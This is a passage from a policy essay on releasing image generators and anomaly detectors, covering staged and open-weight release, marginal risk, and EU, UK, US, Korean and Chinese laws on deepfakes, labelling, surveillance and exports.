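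The developer loses the most control between the third row and the fourth. Vetting works fairly well when the model runs on the developer's server, because the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. When recipients download the model, a single one of them can make the vetting pointless by passing on the file.

### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022, OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, but did not release the model's weights. By 18 May, users had made more than 3 million images. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that the company's filters had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations, or fewer than about 15 violations per 100,000 such images. OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible and began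 admitting up to 1,000 new people a week.

The figure is low, but it leaves out violations the filters missed. The first users were also unusually well behaved. OpenAI had chosen them, knew who they were, and had asked them not to share realistic pictures containing faces.

Access then widened quickly. In July, OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people from its waiting list (OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022)). By late September, DALL·E had 1.5 million users making 2 million images a day, and OpenAI removed the waiting list, saying that it had strengthened its filters since July (OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022)). Developers got access through an API in November.

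Stability AI also planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages. In early August 2022 it gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). But somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first hosted release, according to Solaiman. Stability AI officially published them on 22 August, with a licence and a program that screened finished pictures. It told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could easily adjust this program. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it ran on an ordinary gaming computer.

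The open release of Stable Diffusion led to much more beneficial and much more harmful uses than DALL·E 2 did. Researchers adapted the model to follow sketches, stop generating unwanted concepts and detect its own output. They could also measure how often it copied its training pictures. Other people used open models to build undressing services and add-on models for generating images of named women. Nobody outside OpenAI could do comparable work on DALL·E 2.

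Critics also blamed OpenAI, arguing that it had shown such a generator was possible and published a paper on its method, which helped others to copy it within five months. This argument has some merit, since a successful demonstration attracts money and engineers. But the method behind Stable Diffusion came from a paper published in December 2021, before DALL·E 2 was public, so OpenAI's silence would probably have done little more than delay others.

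The two models also ended differently. OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and its successor, DALL·E 3, from its API on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck, and took DALL·E out of ChatGPT that August.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway had released, disappeared in August 2024 from Runway's page on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. People had downloaded it from there more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article's writers had been asking why Hugging Face hosted a model whose training data included links to child abuse images, and they called its removal a major triumph.

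Users uploaded Stable Diffusion v1.5 again within weeks of its publisher withdrawing it. More than a year after the withdrawal, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million downloads for the new copy in November 2025. Downloads don't correspond to people, because one automated system can fetch a file many times, but the model was plainly still in wide use.

### What a use licence can do

Stable Diffusion's licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (Rombach and Esser, 2022), belongs to the Open RAIL family of licences, which let anyone use and redistribute a model for free but forbid certain uses. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that this licence was adapted from the one for the language model BLOOM.

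The terms for Stable Diffusion forbid exploiting minors, harassing people, and spreading false information to harm somebody. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same limits on the next user. The terms also forbid using the model to interpret medical results or to generate information for law enforcement, such as predictions that somebody will commit a crime. On a plain reading, this rules out a welcome use of a detector, flagging abnormal scans in a hospital, along with an unwelcome one, flagging suspicious people for the police.

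The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". But the published weights contain no mechanism for this, so the clause can't stop somebody from running the model on a disconnected computer. The owners can sue a person who breaks the terms, but they can't take back the release because the copyright permission is irrevocable.

Enforcing the licence requires finding the user and paying lawyers, and Solaiman expects both to be difficult for downloadable models. The person shown in a fake picture generally can't enforce it, because it is an agreement between the model's owner and the user. An identifiable company still has reason to follow the terms, and a hosting site can cite them when it removes something. But the licence does very little to stop an anonymous, malicious user who can run the model on a gaming computer.

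### Hosted models in 2025 and 2026

Staged release has largely disappeared for hosted image generators. DALL·E 2 took more than five months to reach the general public, while Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 is available to all users, including those with free accounts. Only paying customers could use the version that reasons before drawing, so price now restricts some access, as waiting lists used to, though probably for different reasons.

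Safety testing now happens before launch. OpenAI published the safety results for Images 2.5 with the release, on 8 September 2026. Most developers disclose less, but outsiders still saw the results too late to object to the release. OpenAI can release quickly because it can tighten a filter the same day if something goes wrong. A later fix doesn't help people already depicted in harmful images, such as the X users whose photos Grok altered to undress them.

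OpenAI has almost complete control over its old models. It gives at least three months' notice before retiring an image model, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. Under its November 2026 schedule, the model behind Images 2.0, which dates from April 2026, will shut down on 10 February 2027, less than ten months later. OpenAI is also closing the service that lets customers train its models further, and from January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

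These are mostly ordinary product decisions, and they show how hosting can disadvantage users. An illustrator who builds a book around one model's style can lose that style halfway through. A researcher who publishes an experiment on a hosted model may find that nobody can repeat it a year later.

### Open weights and the sites that host them

Open-weight developers now range from cautious to permissive. Black Forest Labs publishes a version of FLUX.2 for non-commercial use, requires users to apply filters or check pictures by hand, and keeps its strongest version on its own servers. Alibaba published Qwen-Image in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses.

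Testing before release matters more for open weights, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Yet the more detailed figures come from OpenAI, which can still fix its models after release. A useful test would also measure what a person can make after removing the filters and training the model on a few pictures of someone, as abusers do.

Hosting sites are the last place where anyone can limit access to an open model, and they have been reluctant to judge what they host. When IEEE Spectrum asked about Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face said it didn't tolerate child abuse material and recommended a safer model. It later said that it had not itself removed the file. Civitai, a site for image models and add-ons, said it didn't know what the training data contained and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Four months earlier, Civitai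 had committed, along with nine other companies including Google and OpenAI, to principles that call for limiting the distribution of models used to make abuse images.

In May 2025 Civitai banned content that reproduces real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users had saved many of the add-on models for making such content, and some uploaded them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders gave the models names like "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity would find nothing, and built a website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new address.

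That website also accepts a model's cryptographic hash. Hugging Face could use the same hashes to block exact copies, though an uploader could get around this by changing a single byte. Civitai's ban still had some value because a teenager who would have typed a name into a search box now has to find the archive first, though it made little difference to people who already knew about the archive.

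### The case for open weights

The usual argument for openness is that if only a few companies can run the best generators, they decide what images everyone else may make. Solaiman notes that most of these companies are in Western countries, while their users are all over the world. Open weights also increase competition. Stability AI (2023) told the US Congress that developers could freely adapt its models and build new applications on them. The company had an interest in saying so, but the amount that others have built on Stable Diffusion supports the claim.

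Privacy is an underrated argument for open release, because people can run an open model on their own computers. A hospital can generate synthetic tumours to train its software without sending patients' scans elsewhere, and a company can work on an unreleased product without sending pictures of it to anyone. The Dutch researchers who generated military vehicles needed a model they could train on their own photographs.

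Another argument for open models, made in Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, is that they let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". The research on memorised training pictures did roughly that, and it produced evidence that artists could use in arguing against Stability AI. Shevlane replies that developers could give researchers this kind of access without publishing the weights, for example by running a researcher's analysis on their own servers and sending back the results. That would work for many studies, but the developer would decide which researchers could examine the model.

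Shevlane also doubts that open weights spread power in the sense that matters. They let each person use a model as they like but give nobody a say in how others use it, and someone whose classmates are making fake pictures of them needs that say more than the freedom to use the model.

Some AI researchers went further in 2022 and argued that both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion did more harm than good. They saw no fundamental social benefit in general image generators beyond entertainment, which they thought couldn't outweigh the harm to people in sexual deepfakes. Others answered that Photoshop and film effects would fail the same test, and that free tools help amateurs who can't pay for professional ones.

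The sceptics were right about the victims but too dismissive of the benefits. Generated pictures now help to train factory inspection systems, provide entertainment, and let many people who can't draw make the pictures they want. But most of these benefits don't require publishing a general model's weights. Someone who wants a birthday card, for example, can use a hosted generator. The benefits specific to open weights are narrower, such as working with private data, unusual adaptations and independent research, and these are the ones a developer should weigh against the harm.

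### How much harm does a release add?

Only the harm that a release adds to what people could already do should count against it. This added harm is called marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this test for open models in 2024. They ask what harm existing tools already cause, how well existing defences work, and what evidence shows that the new model makes things worse.

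Suppose people make 1,000 fake sexual images a month with existing tools. A developer releases a new model, and the next month they make 1,100, including 300 with the new model. If nothing else changed, people would have made 200 of those 300 anyway, so the release added 100. Attributing all 300 to the release would overstate the increase threefold, but dismissing its effect because fakes already existed would ignore the additional 100.

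In 2022 people disagreed about how much harm Stable Diffusion would add. Sceptics said that anybody could already paste a head onto another body in Photoshop, and that early generated nudes were unconvincing. Others said that the skill and time this took protected ordinary people, and that a model trained on three to five pictures would remove the need for both. The second group was right. Users have since shared add-on models depicting people with only small social media followings, whom few forgers would have spent hours faking by hand.

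The added harm from political deception looks small, because falsely captioned photographs already deceive people. A single release can therefore have a high marginal risk for one harm and a low marginal risk for another, a difference hidden by an overall verdict that the model is "safe to release".

How much a new open model adds to the risk of misuse also changes over time. In late 2026, another open model that makes still images about as well as existing ones adds little. A model that keeps a face recognisable from a single photograph better than its predecessors, or that produces video, could add a lot, as the open video models of 2025 may have done for child abuse material.

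Developers can exploit a weakness in the test, because each release becomes part of the existing tools against which people judge the next one. Ten releases that each add 7% to the harm will nearly double it, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own share was minor. A fairer test would also compare each release with what people could do a few years earlier, before the series began.

The test should also apply to hosted models. Grok generated an enormous number of undressing images on top of those made with older software, even though its developer kept the weights private throughout. Hosting a model gives a company ways to prevent harm, but they help only if the company uses them.

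### Why nobody argues about releasing detectors

Anomaly detectors get almost none of this attention, although Schirrmeister and colleagues warned in 2020 that a repressive government could use them. One reason is that withholding the weights would achieve nothing. Hirschorn and Avidan's pose detector has roughly 1,000 parameters, which take up about 4 kilobytes, a millionth of the few gigabytes in Stable Diffusion. A buyer could replace them by training on the cameras' footage.

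The expensive part of that system, the network that finds people and tracks their joints, is already public. Physiotherapists and sports coaches use the same kind of software, so keeping the next version from police would mean keeping it from them too.

The harm from an anomaly detector comes mostly from the system around it, including the cameras, the footage treated as normal, the alarm threshold and the person who acts on an alarm. The same code can be used to inspect metal brackets or to monitor people in a square. In Xinjiang, the police apparently needed only simple rules and a great deal of data. By contrast, someone with an image generator's weights and one photograph has everything they need to do harm.

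The usual argument for openness, that it spreads power, is also weaker for anomaly detectors used for surveillance. Shevlane compares some kinds of AI to handcuffs, which don't spread the power to arrest people when they become widely available. An employee can't simply start using a surveillance system on the boss. If detectors are free to everyone, the people who gain most are those who already own cameras and have authority over the people they film.

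### Controls that would fit a detector

Controls on detectors should therefore apply to their sale and installation. Face recognition provides some precedents. Google's image-analysis service recognises only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limits which customers can use the feature, as Shevlane describes. Since 2022 Microsoft has required customers to apply before they can use its face recognition. A supplier of anomaly detection could ask where the cameras are, what counts as an event, and what happens to anyone the system flags. A railway that sends somebody to look at a suitcase should pass this check more easily than a police force that detains people on the basis of an alert.

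Such checks depend on honest answers from buyers, and the supplier loses money each time it refuses a sale. They are most useful against buyers who have no engineers of their own, such as shops and small cities.

A supplier of anomaly detection software can set contract terms that apply after the sale. It could limit which events the software detects, forbid any link to face recognition, and require the customer to record alerts and how staff responded. It could also require tests with staged incidents to measure the share of incidents the software catches, a figure missing from the French trial. Cameras move and lighting changes, so customers need help with settings long after installation. The supplier can withdraw that help if a customer breaks the terms, an option that the publisher of an image generator's weights doesn't have.

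Suppliers can build some limits into the product. Shevlane mentions licence keys that expire, and software sealed inside hardware that the user can't easily open. Either could work in a camera, where the supplier often controls the device as well as the program. If the camera detects events from a sealed list that includes "person on the tracks", nobody can add "person handing out leaflets" without going back to the supplier. A determined buyer could still take the video stream from the camera and analyse it elsewhere.

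Hosting the analysis would give the supplier the most control, since it could see each new event a customer wants to detect and refuse some of them. This control matters more now that an operator can describe an event to a vision-language model in a sentence. But the supplier would then receive footage of everyone who passes the cameras, which may be a worse privacy problem than the one hosting solves. A compromise is to analyse the video on the customer's premises and send the supplier only the list of events and the number of alerts for each.

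None of this would stop a government that wants to watch its own population. Shevlane suggests that developers could deny their systems to governments that would use them for political repression, and some suppliers might do so. But if a few engineers can rebuild a detector from published papers, refusing to supply it would delay such a government by a few months at most.

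## Laws on video surveillance and on generated images

A company that adds a filter to its image generator or refuses to sell a detector to a police force can reverse that decision at any time, but legislators can make such limits compulsory. Laws on generated images can regulate the tool, the person who makes an image, the site that spreads it, or the label attached to it. Most rules on video surveillance depend on whether the software identifies people, where it runs and what it is for.

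### Banning the tool

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a short list of practices and puts duties on a longer list of "high-risk" ones. It did not originally ban undressing software, and neither did the amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The member states and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes the ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

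It covers two kinds of material. One is a realistic image, video or recording of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material, including material that is wholly synthetic. A developer may not put a system on the EU market in either of these situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
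2. Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it.

An undressing app falls under the first rule. A tool for making nude pictures of consenting adults can stay on the market if its developer has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. General image generators fall under the second rule. Their developers can filter the training data, make the model refuse certain requests, check requests and pictures, and give people a way to report abuse. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

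The regulation gives no number for "sufficiently". OpenAI's newest image models still let through a small share of forbidden sexual images in the company's own test, and the regulation doesn't make clear whether that share is low enough. Open weights raise a harder problem. Deleting a separate filter is hardly a significant technical modification, so a developer that relies on one is probably at risk. Training a model on five pictures of a classmate might count as significant, although it now takes very little skill. On correcting misuse, the regulation sensibly allows for differences in how developers release their models.

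Developers can also fairly complain about the timing. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Even the final guidelines may not settle much, since the Commission describes its guidelines on the Act's earlier bans as non-binding and leaves final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

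The usual reply, which is correct, is that product safety law often uses words like "reasonable", and that a fixed percentage would depend on the test prompts and go out of date within months. This will satisfy a company with its own testing team, but it is less reassuring to a small developer facing a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The ban is narrower than its publicity suggests. It covers pictures of exposed intimate parts and explicit activity, but not realistic pictures of partly nude people that show neither. Many of the pictures Grok made in January 2026 put women in bikinis, so the ban wouldn't cover them. Brightening an existing nude photograph doesn't count as manipulation, because it exposes nothing new.

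It also does little about private users. In Euronews (2026), the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky explains the choice to target technology by saying "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". Euronews lists users among those affected, but the ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a picture therefore seems to be outside the ban and covered only by other laws.

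### Making a picture, and looking at one

Sharing intimate deepfakes became a crime in England and Wales in January 2024, but creating one of an adult remained legal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made creating them an offence too, with effect from February 2026. A person commits the offence by intentionally creating a fake intimate image of an adult without that adult's consent and without reasonably believing that the adult consented. Asking somebody else to make the image is also an offence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the maker wanted to cause distress or planned to share the picture. Older laws covered indecent fake photographs of children.

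South Korea goes further. Since October 2024, making or distributing a sexual deepfake has carried up to seven years in prison, and prosecutors no longer need to show that the maker intended to distribute it. Possessing, buying, storing or viewing one carries up to three years. The penalty for viewing matters for the chat groups where South Korean users traded deepfakes of schoolmates and teachers, since most members may only look.

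Supporters of punishing creation argue that the victim has been wronged before anybody shares the file, and that police can act before it spreads. Opponents object that the state is policing what people do alone on their own computers, and that proving the offence often means searching their devices. These objections have some force for viewing, since somebody can open a file without knowing what it is. They are weaker for making a realistic picture of a real person, because people don't do that by accident.

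South Korean police reported apprehending 682 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, of whom 548 were teenagers. Of those teenagers, 104 were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. The seven-year maximum sentence was probably not written with 15-year-olds in mind, but teenagers are a substantial part of the problem.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women will apply to some private makers once member states put it into national law, which they must do by June 2027. It requires them to criminalise making or altering such a picture and then making it accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The requirement does not cover creating a picture and keeping it, so the laws in England and South Korea remain stricter.

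### Getting a picture taken down

The United States has mostly regulated publication. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic pictures. The maximum sentence is two years if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a minor. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or was meant to, and the offence excludes matters of public concern. Threatening to publish is also a crime, which covers some of the blackmail and domestic abuse cases. An Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026 was the first person convicted under the Act.

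Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

Removal within 48 hours is much faster than the weeks that victims used to wait, but at the rate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have posted about 547,000 more sexualised images in that time. Each victim also has to find the picture first. Removal works best when there are a few pictures on a few cooperative sites, while the EU's ban on tools is better suited to large numbers of pictures from one source. But the ban does nothing about pictures that already exist. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, therefore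 reads it alongside the reporting and remedies in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported the ban because the Act mainly addresses the spread of such pictures rather than their creation.

Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the American rule encourages platforms to remove too much. Platforms have legal protection if they delete a lawful picture in good faith, but they risk a penalty if they leave up an unlawful one. The law has no counter-notice procedure for the person who posted the picture and no specific penalty for a false request. Its exception for matters of public concern applies to the criminal offence but not to the removal rule. Supporters reply that the law covers only intimate pictures, so a false claim about a picture of a politician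 at a podium should be easy to reject. That is a good answer for most political speech, but platforms could still wrongly remove journalism about sexual abuse. A counter-notice procedure would help, though the picture would need to stay offline while somebody reviews the dispute.

Victims still lack a federal right to sue over a forgery itself. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue anyone who knowingly makes such a forgery with intent to disclose it, or who distributes or solicits one. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct is linked to assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, shortly after the Grok episode, and sent it to the House. A right to sue is nearly useless against an anonymous account, though it can help when the victim knows who is responsible, such as an ex-partner,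 and that person has money.

### Requiring a label

Most deceptive pictures aren't intimate, and for these the usual legal requirement is a label. Under the AI Act, companies that provide a generator must mark its output in a form that software can read. Professional users who publish a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious art, satire and fiction. The deepfake duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The marking duty applied at once to systems that came onto the market from that date, and has applied to older ones since 2 December 2026, as Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

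The AI Act doesn't prescribe one kind of watermark. A code of practice sets out measures that companies can use, and Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have found it adequate for showing compliance. The code is voluntary and adds no legal duties (Faegre Drinker, 2026), but a company that doesn't follow it will have to show that its own method works.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require more. Generated pictures that could mislead the public need a visible label, and the accompanying national standard requires the label's text height to be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side. Files also need a hidden label in their metadata. Platforms must check for it and label the post in one of three ways: as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly generated if the user says so, and as suspected if their own software finds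 traces of AI. The third category depends on detectors, which can raise false alarms. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

In China, a company may supply a generated picture without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The record makes it easier to trace forgers, but also satirists, in a country where the government punishes satire about its leaders. In February 2026 the internet regulator reported acting against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content. This figure reflects enforcement effort and does not show how many of the posts would have deceived anyone.

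South Korea's AI Basic Act began requiring labels for generative AI in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. American federal law has no general equivalent, and attempts to go beyond labels for political fakes have fared poorly in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms and the other because it restricted protected speech.

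### Cameras that recognise people

The AI Act's strictest camera rule covers remote biometric identification, which means comparing people's faces, gait or similar features with a database without their active involvement. Since February 2025, police may do this in real time in public places only to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to respond to a terrorist threat or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. They also need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority, though in an emergency the approval can come afterwards.

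The AI Act treats police use of the same software on recordings as high-risk instead of banning it, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* explains. The distinction between live and later matching makes some sense, because a live match can lead to an arrest on the spot. But a protester may not care whether the police identified them that afternoon or the next morning.

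A separate ban covers software that uses biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Software that deduces other traits can be lawful. In its examples, the European Commission does not treat software that estimates the age and gender of people crossing a border as high-risk, unless its purpose is to assess the risk they pose.

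CDT Europe's *Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) warns that the exceptions threaten to undermine the bans on police use. In *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), the digital rights network EDRi fears that they will make public face recognition seem legitimate. Defenders of the exceptions answer that a complete ban would stop police from using face recognition to look for a kidnapped child. Both sides can be right, because a city has to install and test the cameras and software before it can use them to find the child, and they are then available for other searches.

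### A detector that identifies nobody

Hirschorn and Avidan's detector reduces people to moving skeletons and scores each second of movement for how unusual it is. The AI Act's ban on real-time identification doesn't apply because the detector doesn't compare anyone with a database, and it doesn't deduce race or religion either. The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but an alarm about what somebody is doing now is not such a prediction. The Act therefore doesn't ban an ordinary installation of this detector in a railway station.

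Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its supplier claims for it, and the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. The list doesn't include "detecting unusual movement", but it does include emotion recognition, which the Act defines to include inferring intentions from biometric data. The Commission's examples include a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" from gait, movement and the face, and a concert camera used to detect an angry crowd. A system that analyses the same skeletons could therefore fall under different rules if its supplier changed the alarm from "unusual" to "aggressive".

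The table applies these rules to several uses. The last row is an inference from the text, and a court could disagree.

| Use of the software | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police match faces with a watchlist, live, in a public street | Banned, with exceptions |
| Police match faces in recorded video | High-risk |
| Flagging aggression from posture and faces on a police camera | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
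| Inferring emotions at work or school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Detecting cheating in an exam | High-risk |
| Finding people on railway tracks with thermal cameras | Not high-risk |
| Following a suspect between cameras by clothing colour and body outline | Not high-risk as biometric identification |
| Flagging unusual movement in a station without identifying anyone | Largely uncovered, unless police use it to profile people |

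The exception in the last row could be important. Profiling people while detecting or investigating crimes is on the high-risk list, and European data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's behaviour or movements. A police force that scores everyone in a square and stops those with the highest scores would probably be profiling them. A railway that sends somebody to check on a person lying by the tracks probably wouldn't be, but many cases between these two are open to argument.

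Under the Commission's draft, once a use is on the list, a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person check every alarm or by splitting one detector into harmless-looking parts, such as a program that finds joints and another that scores them. But the high-risk duties for these uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting those duties as long as the design stays unchanged, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives suppliers a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid changing their design afterward.

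Some lawyers think the gap is smaller. An article on Mondaq about the cameras at the Paris Olympics argues that such software inevitably processes biometric data because it records faces and bodies, and that finding "unusual situations" means profiling people by their movements. The first claim is weak, because a recording of a face becomes biometric data only through specific technical processing. The second is stronger for a detector based on skeletons than for one that looks for abandoned bags.

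General data protection law applies whether or not the AI Act does, and it can be stricter, as when the city of Nice lost in court over its school cameras. But it works case by case, usually after installation, and people may not know there is anything to complain about. Operators generally have to tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* sets out, but the AI Act has no equivalent duty for a detector that only flags unusual movement.

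### Selling surveillance abroad

The AI Act applies to systems sold or used in Europe, so it doesn't stop a European company from selling a banned system to a government elsewhere. Such sales are a matter for export controls. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a licence to export listed items, including some tools for intercepting phones. Exporters of unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" also need permission if the authorities tell them the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and they must notify the authorities if their own checks reveal such a purpose.

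The catch-all applies much more clearly to spyware than to cameras. It covers items specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunication systems. In its 2024 guidelines, the Commission accepts that face and emotion recognition software may qualify if it can analyse stored video, but excludes ordinary cameras that film people in public. Software that detects unusual behaviour may or may not be covered. Its supplier can say that the cameras are in plain view and that the software was designed for railways, and both statements may be true even if the buyer is the police force of a repressive state.

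The United States has mainly restricted exports according to who the buyer is. In October 2019 it put 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the AI company SenseTime, on a list that restricts American exports to them, citing repression in Xinjiang. With this approach, nobody has to decide whether a chip is a surveillance item, but the listing doesn't stop Hikvision from selling cameras to other governments.

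On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but would exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. But with those exemptions, the draft would not restrict an image model like Qwen-Image, which anyone can already download, and foreign users could still generate pictures on Chinese websites.

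Export control is least useful for small detectors, which a buyer's engineers can rebuild from published papers.

### Why the two sets of rules differ

The prohibitions on generated images have become quite specific. They mostly ban particular harmful outputs, such as a realistic nude of an identifiable person, made without that person's consent. This doesn't restrict illustrators' ordinary work, and lawmakers don't have to decide whether image generators are good or bad in general. Labelling rules are broader because they also apply to harmless pictures, but a hidden mark is only a small burden on honest users.

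Surveillance law can't easily copy this approach. A correct alarm about a person on the ground looks the same whether the operator sends a nurse or an officer who moves homeless people on. The harm depends on the response, so legislators regulate the purpose and place of surveillance instead. The main distinction they draw is whether a system identifies people, because identification threatens anonymity and is fairly easy to define. This leaves a gap for systems that pick people out by behaviour, even though someone may still stop and question those people without knowing their names.

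Governments' self-interest probably also explains some of the exceptions to limits on surveillance. Bans on sexual deepfakes restrict companies and private people, while limits on surveillance restrict governments, which write the laws and buy the cameras. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Self-interest can't explain the whole difference between the two sets of laws, because governments have legitimate uses for cameras and non-consensual nudes have no comparable use.

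### Enforcement across borders

The operator of an undressing site can live in one country, rent servers in another and take customers from anywhere. Sceptics conclude that these laws will mostly be enforced against respectable companies. Regulators have tried to address this by targeting the services that such sites depend on. On the day the EU ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. These companies have offices and assets in Europe, and most users look for an app in a store or a search engine.

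Authorities have also acted against undressing services under laws not written specifically for them. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the undressing app Clothoff, run by a company in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data. The next month Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of another undressing site £50,000 for failing to check its users' ages. South Korean police had long failed to get information from Telegram, but the company began cooperating in late 2024 and helped them identify the leader of a large sexual abuse ring.

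None of this stops somebody from running an open model on an offline computer, as sceptics point out, but it can make the easiest tools harder to find. Its effect will depend on national authorities, and some aren't ready. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).
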